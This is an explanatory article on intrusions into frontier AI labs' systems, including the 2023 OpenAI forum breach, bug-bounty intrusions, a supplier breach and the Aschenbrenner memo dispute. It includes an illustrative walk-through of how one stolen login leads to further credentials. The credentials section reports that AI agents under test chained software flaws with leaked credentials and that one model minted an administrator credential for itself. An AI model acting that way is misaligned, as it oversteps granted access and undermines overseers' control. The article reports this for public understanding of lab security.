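# Intrusions into frontier AI labs' internal systems and how they were handled

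## What an intrusion into an AI lab is and what there is to take

A frontier lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. An intrusion happens when a person or program accesses such a company's internal systems, accounts or private premises without authorisation. In the earliest publicly reported case, in early 2023, an outsider got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. Later intruders include security researchers looking for flaws, an engineer whom US prosecutors accuse of bugging his employer's conference room, and AI models that OpenAI was testing.

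Two other kinds of event are often reported alongside intrusions. The first is accidental exposure, in which a company leaves material open and nobody has to break in. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) described close to 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could fetch without a login, including details of a model Anthropic had not yet announced. The company's web publishing tool made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and nobody had marked these. Anthropic fixed the problem after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, told the company about it.

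In a supplier breach, the intruder stays inside another company's systems, so it doesn't count as an intrusion into the lab. In November 2025 an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel, a firm whose software OpenAI used to study traffic on its website for developers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or keys. A supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software or services the target gets from someone else, does count as an intrusion. The Mixpanel breach would have become one if the attacker had used Mixpanel to get into OpenAI.

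### The systems and what they hold

The Argentine news site Infobae, in *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), argued that every AI lab is now two companies. One builds the model under tight security, while the other pays salaries, sells licences and chats using the same tools as any ordinary business. This distinction is a useful starting point but a little too neat, because the chats on the business side are also full of research from the model side.

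A lab's sales, personnel and IT departments mostly run on software that thousands of other firms also use. In autumn 2026 the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems through flaws in such software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. It reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts, staff messages and contact details for some customers and partners, the article says. An ordinary thief can sell personal data, but someone after the lab's research can use a list of salaries and offers to see whom the lab values and what it might cost to tempt them away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, lists bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates among 44 ways to get at a lab's methods.

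Staff use internal chat and forums to discuss plans and results, complain, and ask for help. At some labs, these channels have held much more. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report that NDTV republished, that the company had kept much of its research documentation on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and GitHub, a service for storing code. OpenAI said it has since restricted access to sensitive work. An intruder who reads such channels learns what the lab is trying, what has worked, and who knows about it.

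Code repositories hold the programs that train, test and serve the models. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, called a monorepo, so anyone with access could look into projects unrelated to their job. Reuters' sources thought the monorepo's density may once have deterred some attackers, but any such protection has weakened now that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools) can sift through that much material. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models.

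Research clusters are the large groups of computers on which a lab trains and tests models. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) named unreleased models as the most important thing to protect there, alongside unpublished methods and the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that open other systems. OpenAI said in June 2024 that its design required several people to approve access to the storage that holds models, and let clusters send data only to internet addresses on an approved list. The design allowed exceptions where research needed them. Clusters also contain sandboxes, closed-off environments where researchers stress-test new models. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of these and other internal tools, which employees often modified. OpenAI said it now reviews them regularly.

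Production systems need a working copy of the model to answer customers, and they handle both what customers type and what the model replies. Maginative's *OpenAI Calls for Evolution in AI Infrastructure Security* relayed OpenAI's argument that a model must be online to power ChatGPT and is therefore a target. A lab cannot keep the model, its most valuable file, entirely offline and still sell the product.

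Some routes can expose information from any of these systems. The definition includes private premises because people discuss such information in meeting rooms. Internal AI assistants, which may have broad access to a lab's code and documents, can also expose material to employees who aren't cleared to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported that security staff at the labs are increasingly worried about this risk.

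### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner named the two most important assets as model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run and adapt the model without paying for the research that produced it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how a lab designs and trains its models. The RAND study, which calls them algorithmic insights, found them spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

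Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the methods that made chatbots usable, shows why a conversation can be worth stealing. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The first model then trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly. A capable team could start work from this description, even though it contains no code. No theft took place in this case, since OpenAI and others published the method. But if a rival had read about it in a staff chat before publication, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argued, it could have improved every language model it trained from then on, though it would not have gained a finished model. A real chat thread would probably also mention which variants had failed, saving the rival some expensive experiments.

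Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, largely through better methods. At that rate, it falls to about an eighth in two years. This is the rate for the whole field, not the private lead of any one lab, so it gives only a rough sense of what a thief could gain from stolen methods. A thief needs computers, data and engineers to use a stolen method, though one without them could sell it to someone who has them. The advantage a method gives also fades, after weeks in some cases and years in others.

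After an intrusion, a lab will usually say, if it can, that nobody reached the weights. That is important, but the intruder may still have taken the lab's methods, some of which fit in a short message or on a screen that a visitor can glimpse. The RAND study found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect.

### How one credential leads to another

Most intruders get hold of one account first and work outward from it to what they want. Much of the skill lies in finding what that account connects to.

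Dana, an invented engineer, signs in once each morning with a password and a code from her phone. The sign-in service then issues access tokens, which let whoever holds them use the lab's chat, mail and code systems for the rest of the day without entering the password again. One morning Dana types her password and code into a convincing copy of the sign-in page. The intruder running the copy enters both on the real page within seconds and receives the tokens himself.

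He searches chat for the word "key" and finds one that a colleague pasted months ago for a test server. He can reset Dana's passwords for services outside the shared sign-in, since those services send reset links to her email. From the code repository he learns how the internal systems fit together, and an old configuration file there contains another key, which opens a storage area on the research cluster that Dana never had permission to enter. The intruder has not broken any software, and in the logs his activity looks like an engineer reading messages and downloading code.

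Labs try to interrupt this chain in several places. OpenAI said in 2024 that permissions for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them, and that it kept keys in a dedicated service that released them only to approved users and programs. The second measure addresses the worst step in Dana's story, as long as nobody has left a copy of a key somewhere else. The experts in the RAND study judged that attackers at every level of ability, including amateurs, could exploit credentials exposed in this way.

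In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a chain of this kind. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that they had combined previously unknown software flaws with user credentials that had leaked onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself, instead of having to steal one.

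### Who the intruders are

The outsider in the 2023 intrusion seems to have been the simplest kind, a lone hacker who, OpenAI's executives believed, had no link to a foreign government. Criminal groups want something they can sell or hold to ransom, so customer records may interest them more than a training method. States have more patience and resources, and they can combine hacking with recruiting a lab's staff. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access the company gave them, and so starts with about as much access as Dana's intruder ended up with. These kinds can overlap, as when a US jury in January 2026 convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

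Invited researchers come in through a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to find and report security flaws under set rules. The two sides may disagree about what the rules allow. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum.

AI agents are the newest kind and fit the older categories badly. In the July 2026 case they were already running on the lab's own machines, and OpenAI attributed their actions to attempts to complete cybersecurity tests it had set them. Agents are also tools in the hands of the other intruders, which upsets the usual way of ranking attackers. RAND sorts them into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation:

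| Class | People | Time | Budget of up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | one, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 |
| Professional opportunist | one, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | ten | several months | $1 million |
| Leading state-backed group | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| Top state, top priority | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

The third class also includes insiders, who have far less money and expertise than the syndicates but take a comparable investment to defend against. RAND drew up the scale in 2024. Two years later, according to Infobae, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code in under 72 hours, using less than $3,000 of AI services. That time and budget would put the intrusion near the bottom of the table, although the researchers had expertise that an amateur would not.

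### How the cases become public

Most of what outsiders know about these intrusions comes from company notices, leaks to the press, court filings and researchers' reports. Each type of source has fairly predictable gaps.

A company's notice is usually the quickest source on whose data an intruder took, but it is less useful for learning how the intrusion happened. OpenAI published its Mixpanel notice the day after receiving the affected dataset, but did not explain how the attacker had got into Mixpanel. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reported that the attacker had used a fraudulent text message. Three weeks after publishing the notice, OpenAI amended it to say that some ChatGPT users were affected, as well as the developers it had first named. A company's wording can also leave an important point unclear. Anthropic said that its monitoring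 flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the researchers reported it, and that it cut off their access the same day. It did not give the times, so readers cannot tell whether the monitoring flagged the activity before or after Cathedral's agents had read the salaries and transcripts.

Outside reviewers can help, within the limits the company sets. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs that Axios dated to weeks before the breach would fall outside that period.

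Leaks to reporters reveal what a company chose not to disclose. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 breach but not the public, on the grounds that the intruder had taken no customer or partner information. But people who leak have often lost an internal argument about security, and reporters seldom name them. They may know much more about how management reacted than about what the intruder copied.

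Court filings give dates, devices and messages in unusual detail, but they are one side's allegations until a court has tested them. Prosecutors include what they need to prove a crime, so they rarely mention whether the employer ignored earlier warnings.

Researchers' reports explain the technical route best, though even these omit some details. Inc. Russia reported that Cathedral withheld the names of the flawed programs for security reasons, and that Anthropic complained the firm had exaggerated the national-security implications. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to companies and the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising, while Anthropic has an interest in a reassuring one. Both sides accept that Cathedral entered sales, personnel and IT systems through other companies' software, so that is the safest part of the account to rely on.

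All four kinds of source depend on someone noticing the intrusion. A careful thief who used a valid token to read a lab's chat for a month and then left might appear in none of them, so the number of known cases is at best a lower limit.

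## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's employee forum and the decision not to report it

On 4 July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of how the company designs its AI. OpenAI had told its employees and board, but not the public or the police. The report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), relied on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. Other outlets covered the story within days, but most had only the Times' account and a short statement from OpenAI, so their agreement adds little to the evidence.

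According to the two people, the hacker copied details from an online forum where employees talked about OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and houses its AI. Executives told employees about the breach in April 2023, at an all-hands meeting in the company's San Francisco offices.

OpenAI has confirmed that the executives also told the board. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* says the board heard the news at the all-hands meeting, while the Times did not say when or where the directors heard it. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a shorter version of the Times' report, does not mention the board. What the directors heard is unknown. They could have overruled the executives, so it would be useful to know whether anyone described the stolen discussions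 to them or raised the question of calling the FBI.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox Business that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and was continuing to invest in security. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI disagreed with the account of its security given by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent the board a memo about weak security. She said the disagreement extended to his account of this incident, which OpenAI had dealt with and told the board about before he joined. OpenAI did not explain in either comment what the security issue was or why it had not reported the breach to the FBI.

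### What the hacker reached

The Times wrote of "internal messaging systems" and "an online forum", which could mean anything from one discussion board to most of what employees wrote to each other. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* reported that, according to the company, source code and customer data were safe. The Dutch site Tweakers' *'OpenAI hield diefstal bedrijfsgeheimen verborgen'* added that employees used the forum to discuss services OpenAI had not yet announced. The Times did not include that detail, which may only be a loose paraphrase of its phrase "latest technologies".

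Reuters published more details in November 2026 in an investigation into OpenAI's security, which AsiaOne also ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). According to the version NDTV carried, an outsider who hacked into OpenAI in 2023 took details about GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company.

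If Reuters was describing the same breach, the accounts are fairly consistent, because employees can use Slack's open channels much like a forum. If OpenAI's answer is accurate, the breach did not extend to private channels or direct messages. The answer concerns only who could read the channels, so it does not establish how sensitive the discussions were. OpenAI's open channels may have held much more than the announcements and social plans found in such channels at many companies, given how much research documentation OpenAI used to keep on Slack.

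The phrase "details about GPT-4" is just as vague. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that GPT-4 had finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, in 2022. Employees therefore had a largely complete model to talk about by early 2023. When OpenAI released it that March, its technical report left out the model's size, architecture and training method. Reuters did not report whether the hacker found those facts on Slack, which competitors badly wanted, or only things like test scores and launch plans, which the public mostly learned in March anyway.

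How the hacker got in is also unknown. Any employee could read the channels that OpenAI described to Reuters, so one employee's password or access token might have been enough. OpenAI said it fixed an underlying issue, which sounds more like a flaw in software or settings than one person's mistake. Both could be involved, though, for example if a company lets people sign in with only a password and someone loses theirs. The published accounts also omit how long the hacker had access and who noticed. Up to four months could have passed between the break-in and the all-hands meeting.

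### One breach or two

The dates are harder to reconcile. Reuters reported that Aschenbrenner wrote his memo in 2023 and shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider hacked into OpenAI. He gave a similar order of events in his interview with Patel, saying that he wrote the memo, that a "major security incident" occurred a few weeks later, and that the incident prompted him to go to the board.

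But Aschenbrenner belonged to the initial superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Bourgeois said the company had dealt with the forum breach before Aschenbrenner joined. If he wrote the memo as an employee, an incident that followed it must have happened after he joined.

Either somebody has the order of events wrong, or OpenAI suffered two intrusions in 2023. If there were two, the details about GPT-4 and Slack might belong to the later one, and nobody has said publicly how OpenAI decided whether to report it. The Times took Aschenbrenner's interview remark as a reference to the forum breach, and OpenAI's reply did not suggest that he had meant anything else. A footnote to Patel's transcript does little to clarify this, since it records only that a link once attached to the remark pointed to the wrong incident.

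The simpler reading is that both news reports describe the same breach, since each describes an outsider who took details of OpenAI's technology from staff discussions in 2023. The evidence for the GPT-4 detail is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the story, and too weak to draw much from.

### Why OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI

According to the Times' two sources, the executives did not announce the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Nor did they think the breach endangered national security, since they took the hacker for a private individual who had "no known ties" to any foreign state. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

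The Times put that last fact directly after the belief about the hacker but didn't say that one had led to the other. Fox Business and TechRepublic said it had, while SecurityWeek gave both reasons for both decisions. The Fox Business and TechRepublic version makes the most sense, because the theft of customer data would affect whether outsiders need a warning, while a hacker's foreign ties would affect whether the government would take a special interest. But this is the outlets' inference, since neither OpenAI nor the Times' sources stated it.

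There is a reasonable case for what the executives did. They told the entire staff and the board, which suggests they were not trying to hide the breach, and they fixed the flaw. No customer passwords or records were stolen, so customers could not have done anything useful with the news. Breach-notification laws in US states generally cover personal information, so the theft of research discussions would not normally trigger them.

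Announcing the breach could also have done some harm. Other hackers would have learned that OpenAI's staff discussed their designs on a forum that an outsider had been able to access. The announcement might also have raised the price of the stolen material by confirming that it was genuine.

The Times noted when it revealed the breach that there was little evidence that AI at the time posed a significant national-security risk. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found it not significantly more dangerous than a search engine, and Meta was giving away the designs of its own systems. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm if someone else had it, though she said it might speed something up for "a bad actor down the road". Amodei had an interest in saying so, because her company sells such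 models. But she was discussing the theft of technology more than a year newer than anything in the forum, and OpenAI's hacker had not taken a model.

### Why customer data is the wrong measure of the theft

OpenAI had a good reason not to warn customers about the 2023 breach, since it exposed no customer data. When an attacker copied names and email addresses from Mixpanel in 2025, OpenAI's public notice was of some use because the affected developers could watch for fraudulent emails. Nobody outside the company could have taken a similar precaution in 2023.

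Harm to users is a poor guide to how much a theft matters, however. By this standard, a company would have to announce the loss of a mailing list but not the loss of a training method, even if the method took years to develop and the addresses were already on the internet. OpenAI behaved roughly this way in the two cases. It consistently measured the harm to its users, but the harm in 2023 was not to them.

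Most of the harm from the breach fell on OpenAI, which lost commercially valuable secrets. Its partner Microsoft also had an interest in those secrets, and the published accounts do not mention whether OpenAI told Microsoft about the breach. Other labs might have wanted to check their own messaging systems for the same flaw, and a confidential warning would have been enough for them to do so.

People have argued most about the US government's stake. The reassurance about the models of 2023 and 2024 only partly applies here, because some OpenAI employees feared that China or another adversary could steal technology that was then mostly a tool for work and research but might later endanger national security. A stolen method can improve later models, whereas a stolen model gets better only if the thief improves it. Nobody outside the company can say whether the employees' fear was justified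 without knowing how long any methods discussed in the forum stayed useful. The executives could have checked what the hacker had read, and finding nothing of lasting value would have been a much better reason for their decision than the one the Times' sources reported.

The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* responded to the story by calling on Congress to make breach notification mandatory. The advocacy group also wanted AI companies to promptly disclose any breach or vulnerability to the public. Taken literally, this would require labs to publicize vulnerabilities before fixing them. A duty to report stolen research confidentially to the government would have covered the 2023 case at much less risk, provided it applied whether or not personal data was also stolen.

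### How much OpenAI could know about the hacker

A company investigating a break-in works mostly from its own systems' records. These show the account and internet address the intruder used, the times of access, and perhaps the pages opened. The intruder controls much of this information. They can connect through a rented server or a stranger's infected computer, and they can work the hours of another time zone.

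A hacker who boasts online, demands money in a clumsy email or forgets to hide a home connection is probably not working for an intelligence service. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual, which suggests they had some evidence, possibly of this kind. They may have known the person's name, or only an online alias. The reports do not include the basis for their conclusion, so readers cannot judge how sound it was.

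"No known ties" is a weaker finding than it sounds, because its value depends on how thoroughly somebody looked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that states carry out ten in every 100 intrusions of this kind, and that half of those ten leave no sign of a state's involvement. A company that finds no such sign could be looking at any of the 90 private intrusions or the five well-hidden state ones, so the chance that a state was involved is five in 95, or about 5 per cent. That is about half the 10 per cent chance before the company looked, but it is far from ruling a state out.

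OpenAI said in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group had tried to plant malware on employees' computers, according to Fortune (2024). The company was therefore able to spot a possible foreign link by then, even if it could only make the connection tentatively. The group had posed as an ordinary ChatGPT user writing to customer support, so anyone going by first impressions would have taken it for a private individual.

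Private and state hackers are also harder to separate than the executives' reasoning implied. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told TechRepublic in 2024 that both state-backed groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI companies. A mercenary may break in first and look for a buyer afterwards, and even a hobbyist who had not planned to sell might later accept an offer. For national security, where the stolen discussions went therefore matters at least as much as who took them, and OpenAI could not have learned their destination from its own logs.

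Even if the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, that was not entirely reassuring. GZERO Media relayed the concern that if a private individual could breach OpenAI's systems, so could a foreign adversary such as China. RAND's scale of attackers places individuals working alone in its two lowest classes, so a breach by one would reflect worse on OpenAI's defences than a breach by a more capable attacker.

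OpenAI could argue that it had fixed the flaw and that one flaw proves nothing about the rest of its security. The fix would prevent later intrusions by the same route, but someone else could have used that route before OpenAI closed it. A patient intruder would have left fewer traces than the one who was caught, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI searched its records for earlier intrusions.

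### What the FBI could have added

Breaking into a company's computers and stealing trade secrets are both federal crimes in the United States, whoever commits them. The lack of a foreign connection may have made the case less urgent for the FBI, but the bureau still had authority to investigate it.

Investigators have powers that a company lacks. With the right legal orders, they can make internet, email and payment companies hand over records, which is often how they identify the person using an address on a rented server. They can ask police abroad for help, and compare the hacker's tools and addresses with those from other victims' cases and from intelligence that no company sees. If they find the person, they can search computers and phones, and perhaps learn what the hacker kept and whether anyone else received it. Tweakers reported that many companies pass on such incidents so that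 investigators can check, for example, whether a hostile state was behind them. It gave no examples or figures, so its report is weak evidence of what other companies were doing in 2023, but OpenAI's case called for exactly that kind of check.

Reporting the breach to the FBI would not have guaranteed a result. The FBI might have given low priority to a theft of chat messages with no ransom demand and no harmed customers. The hacker might have lived in a country that does not cooperate with US police. An inquiry can take many months, and the bureau does not always share what it learns with the victim.

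Reporting the breach would have taken OpenAI a modest amount of work. Lawyers and security staff would have spent time preserving records and answering questions, and the company would have had to explain to outsiders what was secret and why. The larger drawback was that OpenAI could no longer have decided how far the case went once agents had it. A prosecution would probably have made the breach public at a time prosecutors chose. OpenAI had just decided to keep the breach quiet, so it had an obvious reason to dislike that prospect, although no source reports that its executives raised it.

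The executives' reasoning is weakest on the decision not to tell the FBI. They could have reported the breach to the bureau confidentially the same afternoon and still said nothing in public, which was defensible because customers had nothing to protect themselves from. They didn't call because of what they believed about the hacker's identity, but investigators were better placed to check that belief. Calling would have meant losing some time and a little control if the executives were right, but it was also their best chance of finding out if they were wrong.

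OpenAI did go to the FBI in 2026, when it found a recording device in one of its conference rooms. Any later inquiry into the 2023 breach would have been harder. The Times published its report about 15 months after the all-hands meeting, and internet companies would usually have deleted the kind of connection records that might have led to the hacker well before the report came out.

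## The Aschenbrenner memo, his dismissal and the 2024 revelation

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, in his early twenties. He had grown up in Germany, graduated as valedictorian from Columbia University at 19, and worked for a charity that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried funded until his business collapsed in November 2022. At OpenAI he worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems. The Times described him as a technical program manager and Reuters as a researcher. Neither title suggests he was responsible for protecting the company's secrets, so his memo about security criticised other people's work.

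Aschenbrenner's colleagues disagreed about him, according to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025). Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, praised him for taking charge of a stalled project to make ChatGPT's text easier to identify. A current OpenAI researcher remembered him antagonising senior people in meetings to an alarming degree.

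### The memo and the board

The memo is not public, but three people told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that its title was "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Aschenbrenner more or less explained the joke a year later in *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that on the current course the leading Chinese labs would be in San Francisco and London. If China can copy whatever OpenAI learns, OpenAI is in effect doing China's research. He told Patel that he had called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" in the memo to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. No published account describes the weaknesses he listed or the fixes he proposed, so it is hard to judge how useful the memo was to the people who had to act on it.

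Aschenbrenner says he shared the memo with a few colleagues and a couple of members of leadership, who mostly found it helpful, and sent it to a couple of board members only after the security incident. Press reports tended to shorten this sequence. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send his memo to the board. That is consistent with his account, but a reader could easily conclude that he also wrote the memo in response to the breach. If Aschenbrenner is right, some of OpenAI's leaders had his warning before the incident.

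Reuters places all of this in 2023 but gives no months, so the incident may not have been the forum breach. It is also unclear which directors read the memo. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Several directors lost their seats, so some of the memo's readers may have had only weeks to act on it.

Aschenbrenner said that days after he went to the board, leadership made it very clear that they were unhappy with him. The directors had apparently been pressing them about security. The human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo, and someone there told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He conceded to Patel that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

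Patel, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, suggested in OpenAI's defence that he had gone outside the chain of command. The defence isn't strong, because Aschenbrenner had already shown the memo to members of leadership, and the board's job is to oversee them. The complaint about racism had more merit than Aschenbrenner acknowledged. A memo about Chinese spies can easily put Chinese colleagues under suspicion, and The Star noted that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude workers because of their nationality. In his later essays, Aschenbrenner proposed vetting and monitoring everyone who needs to know the details of an important method. It isn't known whether he was as careful in the memo.

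### The dismissal

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported the firings, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. It was not clear what the two men had leaked. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, citing The Information, added that the firings followed an internal investigation.

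Aschenbrenner described that investigation to Patel in June. He said a chat with a lawyer quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and on how well a company should guard it. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had done during the fight over Altman. Aschenbrenner had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return, though most employees had.

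The company then went through his digital records and found a document he had shared externally. He called it a brainstorming paper on the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, and said he had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which was normal at OpenAI at the time. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it. A link to internal slides remained, but it did not work for outsiders.

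Aschenbrenner said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He thought this was harmless because OpenAI had announced its superalignment team in July 2023 with a four-year horizon, which ends in mid-2027. But a deadline for solving a research problem is not quite the same as a company's internal expectation of when AGI will arrive, and the remark about missing timelines could have embarrassed OpenAI even if the dates were not secret.

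He said OpenAI also made two smaller charges against him. It accused him of being unforthcoming because he had not at first remembered who received the document, which was by then more than six months old. It also disliked that he had told outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

The memo came up again when OpenAI dismissed him. According to Aschenbrenner, the company told him it would have given him only a warning for the leak if he had not already received one for the memo.

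OpenAI did not respond in June when Transformer asked for comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. It did respond a month later, when the Times was preparing its report on the breach.

| Point | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The leak | He shared a safety paper, with sensitive details removed, for feedback | It told staff he had leaked, and told him the line on AGI planning was confidential (both by his account) |
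| The warning | Human resources warned him for going to the board | Its statement to the Times does not mention a warning |
| The memo's part in the dismissal | A "major reason" | His security concerns "did not lead to his separation" |
| His conduct in the investigation | He had forgotten who received an old document | He was unforthcoming (by his account) |
| The state of security | Far too weak against foreign states | It disagrees with his description |

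Much of what looks like OpenAI's case therefore comes from Aschenbrenner, whom it fired. Accounts also differ on who received the leak. According to Morris, The Information reported that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked to journalists, but Aschenbrenner mentioned only researchers.

Aschenbrenner's and OpenAI's accounts of the memo conflict less than they first seem to. Aschenbrenner said that the leak was the offence and that the earlier warning over the memo raised the penalty. OpenAI could accept this and still maintain that it objected only to how he raised his concerns. That reading is a little strained, because Goldman reported that the company's denial covered concerns he had raised with the board. OpenAI presumably has a copy of any official warning and perhaps notes of the final meeting, and publishing them would settle most of the argument.

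Aschenbrenner and OpenAI had other reasons for friction. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner said he had pressed leadership to keep its public commitments and had questioned partnerships with authoritarian governments. He told the Times that his dismissal was politically motivated, and the commentary *OpenAI #8* took his story as a sign that the company treated raising concerns as a threat. But OpenAI had promoted him only a few months before firing him. If the promotion came after the warning, the memo had not ended his career there.

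The memo probably counted against Aschenbrenner in some way, since his account is specific and OpenAI has addressed little of it. There is only his word that it was a major reason for his dismissal.

Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party Aschenbrenner had casually told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two said they overheard it. Aschenbrenner and Wang denied through spokespeople that this happened, and Goldman reported that the alleged exchange had nothing to do with Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

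Aschenbrenner could speak publicly partly because he had refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement. He left OpenAI shortly before his first shares were due, and the company offered him the equity anyway, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed.

### The argument of Situational Awareness

In June 2024, the month of the Patel interview, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He was also launching an investment fund that bets on rapid progress in AI, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. He stood to gain if investors accepted his forecasts, but it is not obvious how he would gain if they believed the labs had poor security. The series' argument about lab security can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

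1. Labs could build AGI by about 2027 and far more capable systems soon afterwards, which would give whoever controls them a decisive military advantage.
2. Stolen weights would give a rival the finished system. Stolen methods would save it years of work, and the labs are developing the most important methods now.
3. China's intelligence services can defeat the security of an ordinary start-up, and they will try much harder once their government understands what AGI is worth.
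4. The labs have roughly the security of an ordinary start-up, and protecting weights against a state takes years of preparation.
5. A lead of a year or two would leave time to make these systems safe, while a lead of a month or two would not.

The labs should tighten security at once, starting with their methods, and work with the government on defences that can withstand attacks by a state.

Aschenbrenner based his claim about methods on an estimate that better methods improve computing efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly 3.2. Two years of such progress is worth a tenfold increase in computing power, and four years a hundredfold. He guessed that US export controls on chips raise computing costs for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, so stealing one year's worth of secrets could roughly offset the controls. After the breach became public, GZERO Media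 made a similar point, arguing that Washington will have to change its approach if Beijing can simply take what it needs from careless companies.

The calculation gives the value of a full lead over a rival that makes no discoveries of its own. Until a few years earlier, labs had published most of their methods, so competitors could use them to keep up. Aschenbrenner expected the gap to widen because the leading labs had stopped publishing.

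Aschenbrenner cited Google as evidence of weak security, even though he thought it probably had the best defences of any lab. He read Google DeepMind's own safety framework as putting the company at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. He also described how the Google employee whom a jury later convicted had taken code from the company by pasting it into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal account.

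Some of the remedies he proposed are fairly ordinary. Trading firms protect methods that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he thought labs could copy their habits. Perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the full details of any one breakthrough. To resist a determined state, he wanted much more: data centres with no connection to outside networks, researchers working in secure rooms, and several people's approval before any code runs. He thought this would need the government's help. An unnamed security expert had told him that even after a private company's crash security programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority.

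### Objections to the argument

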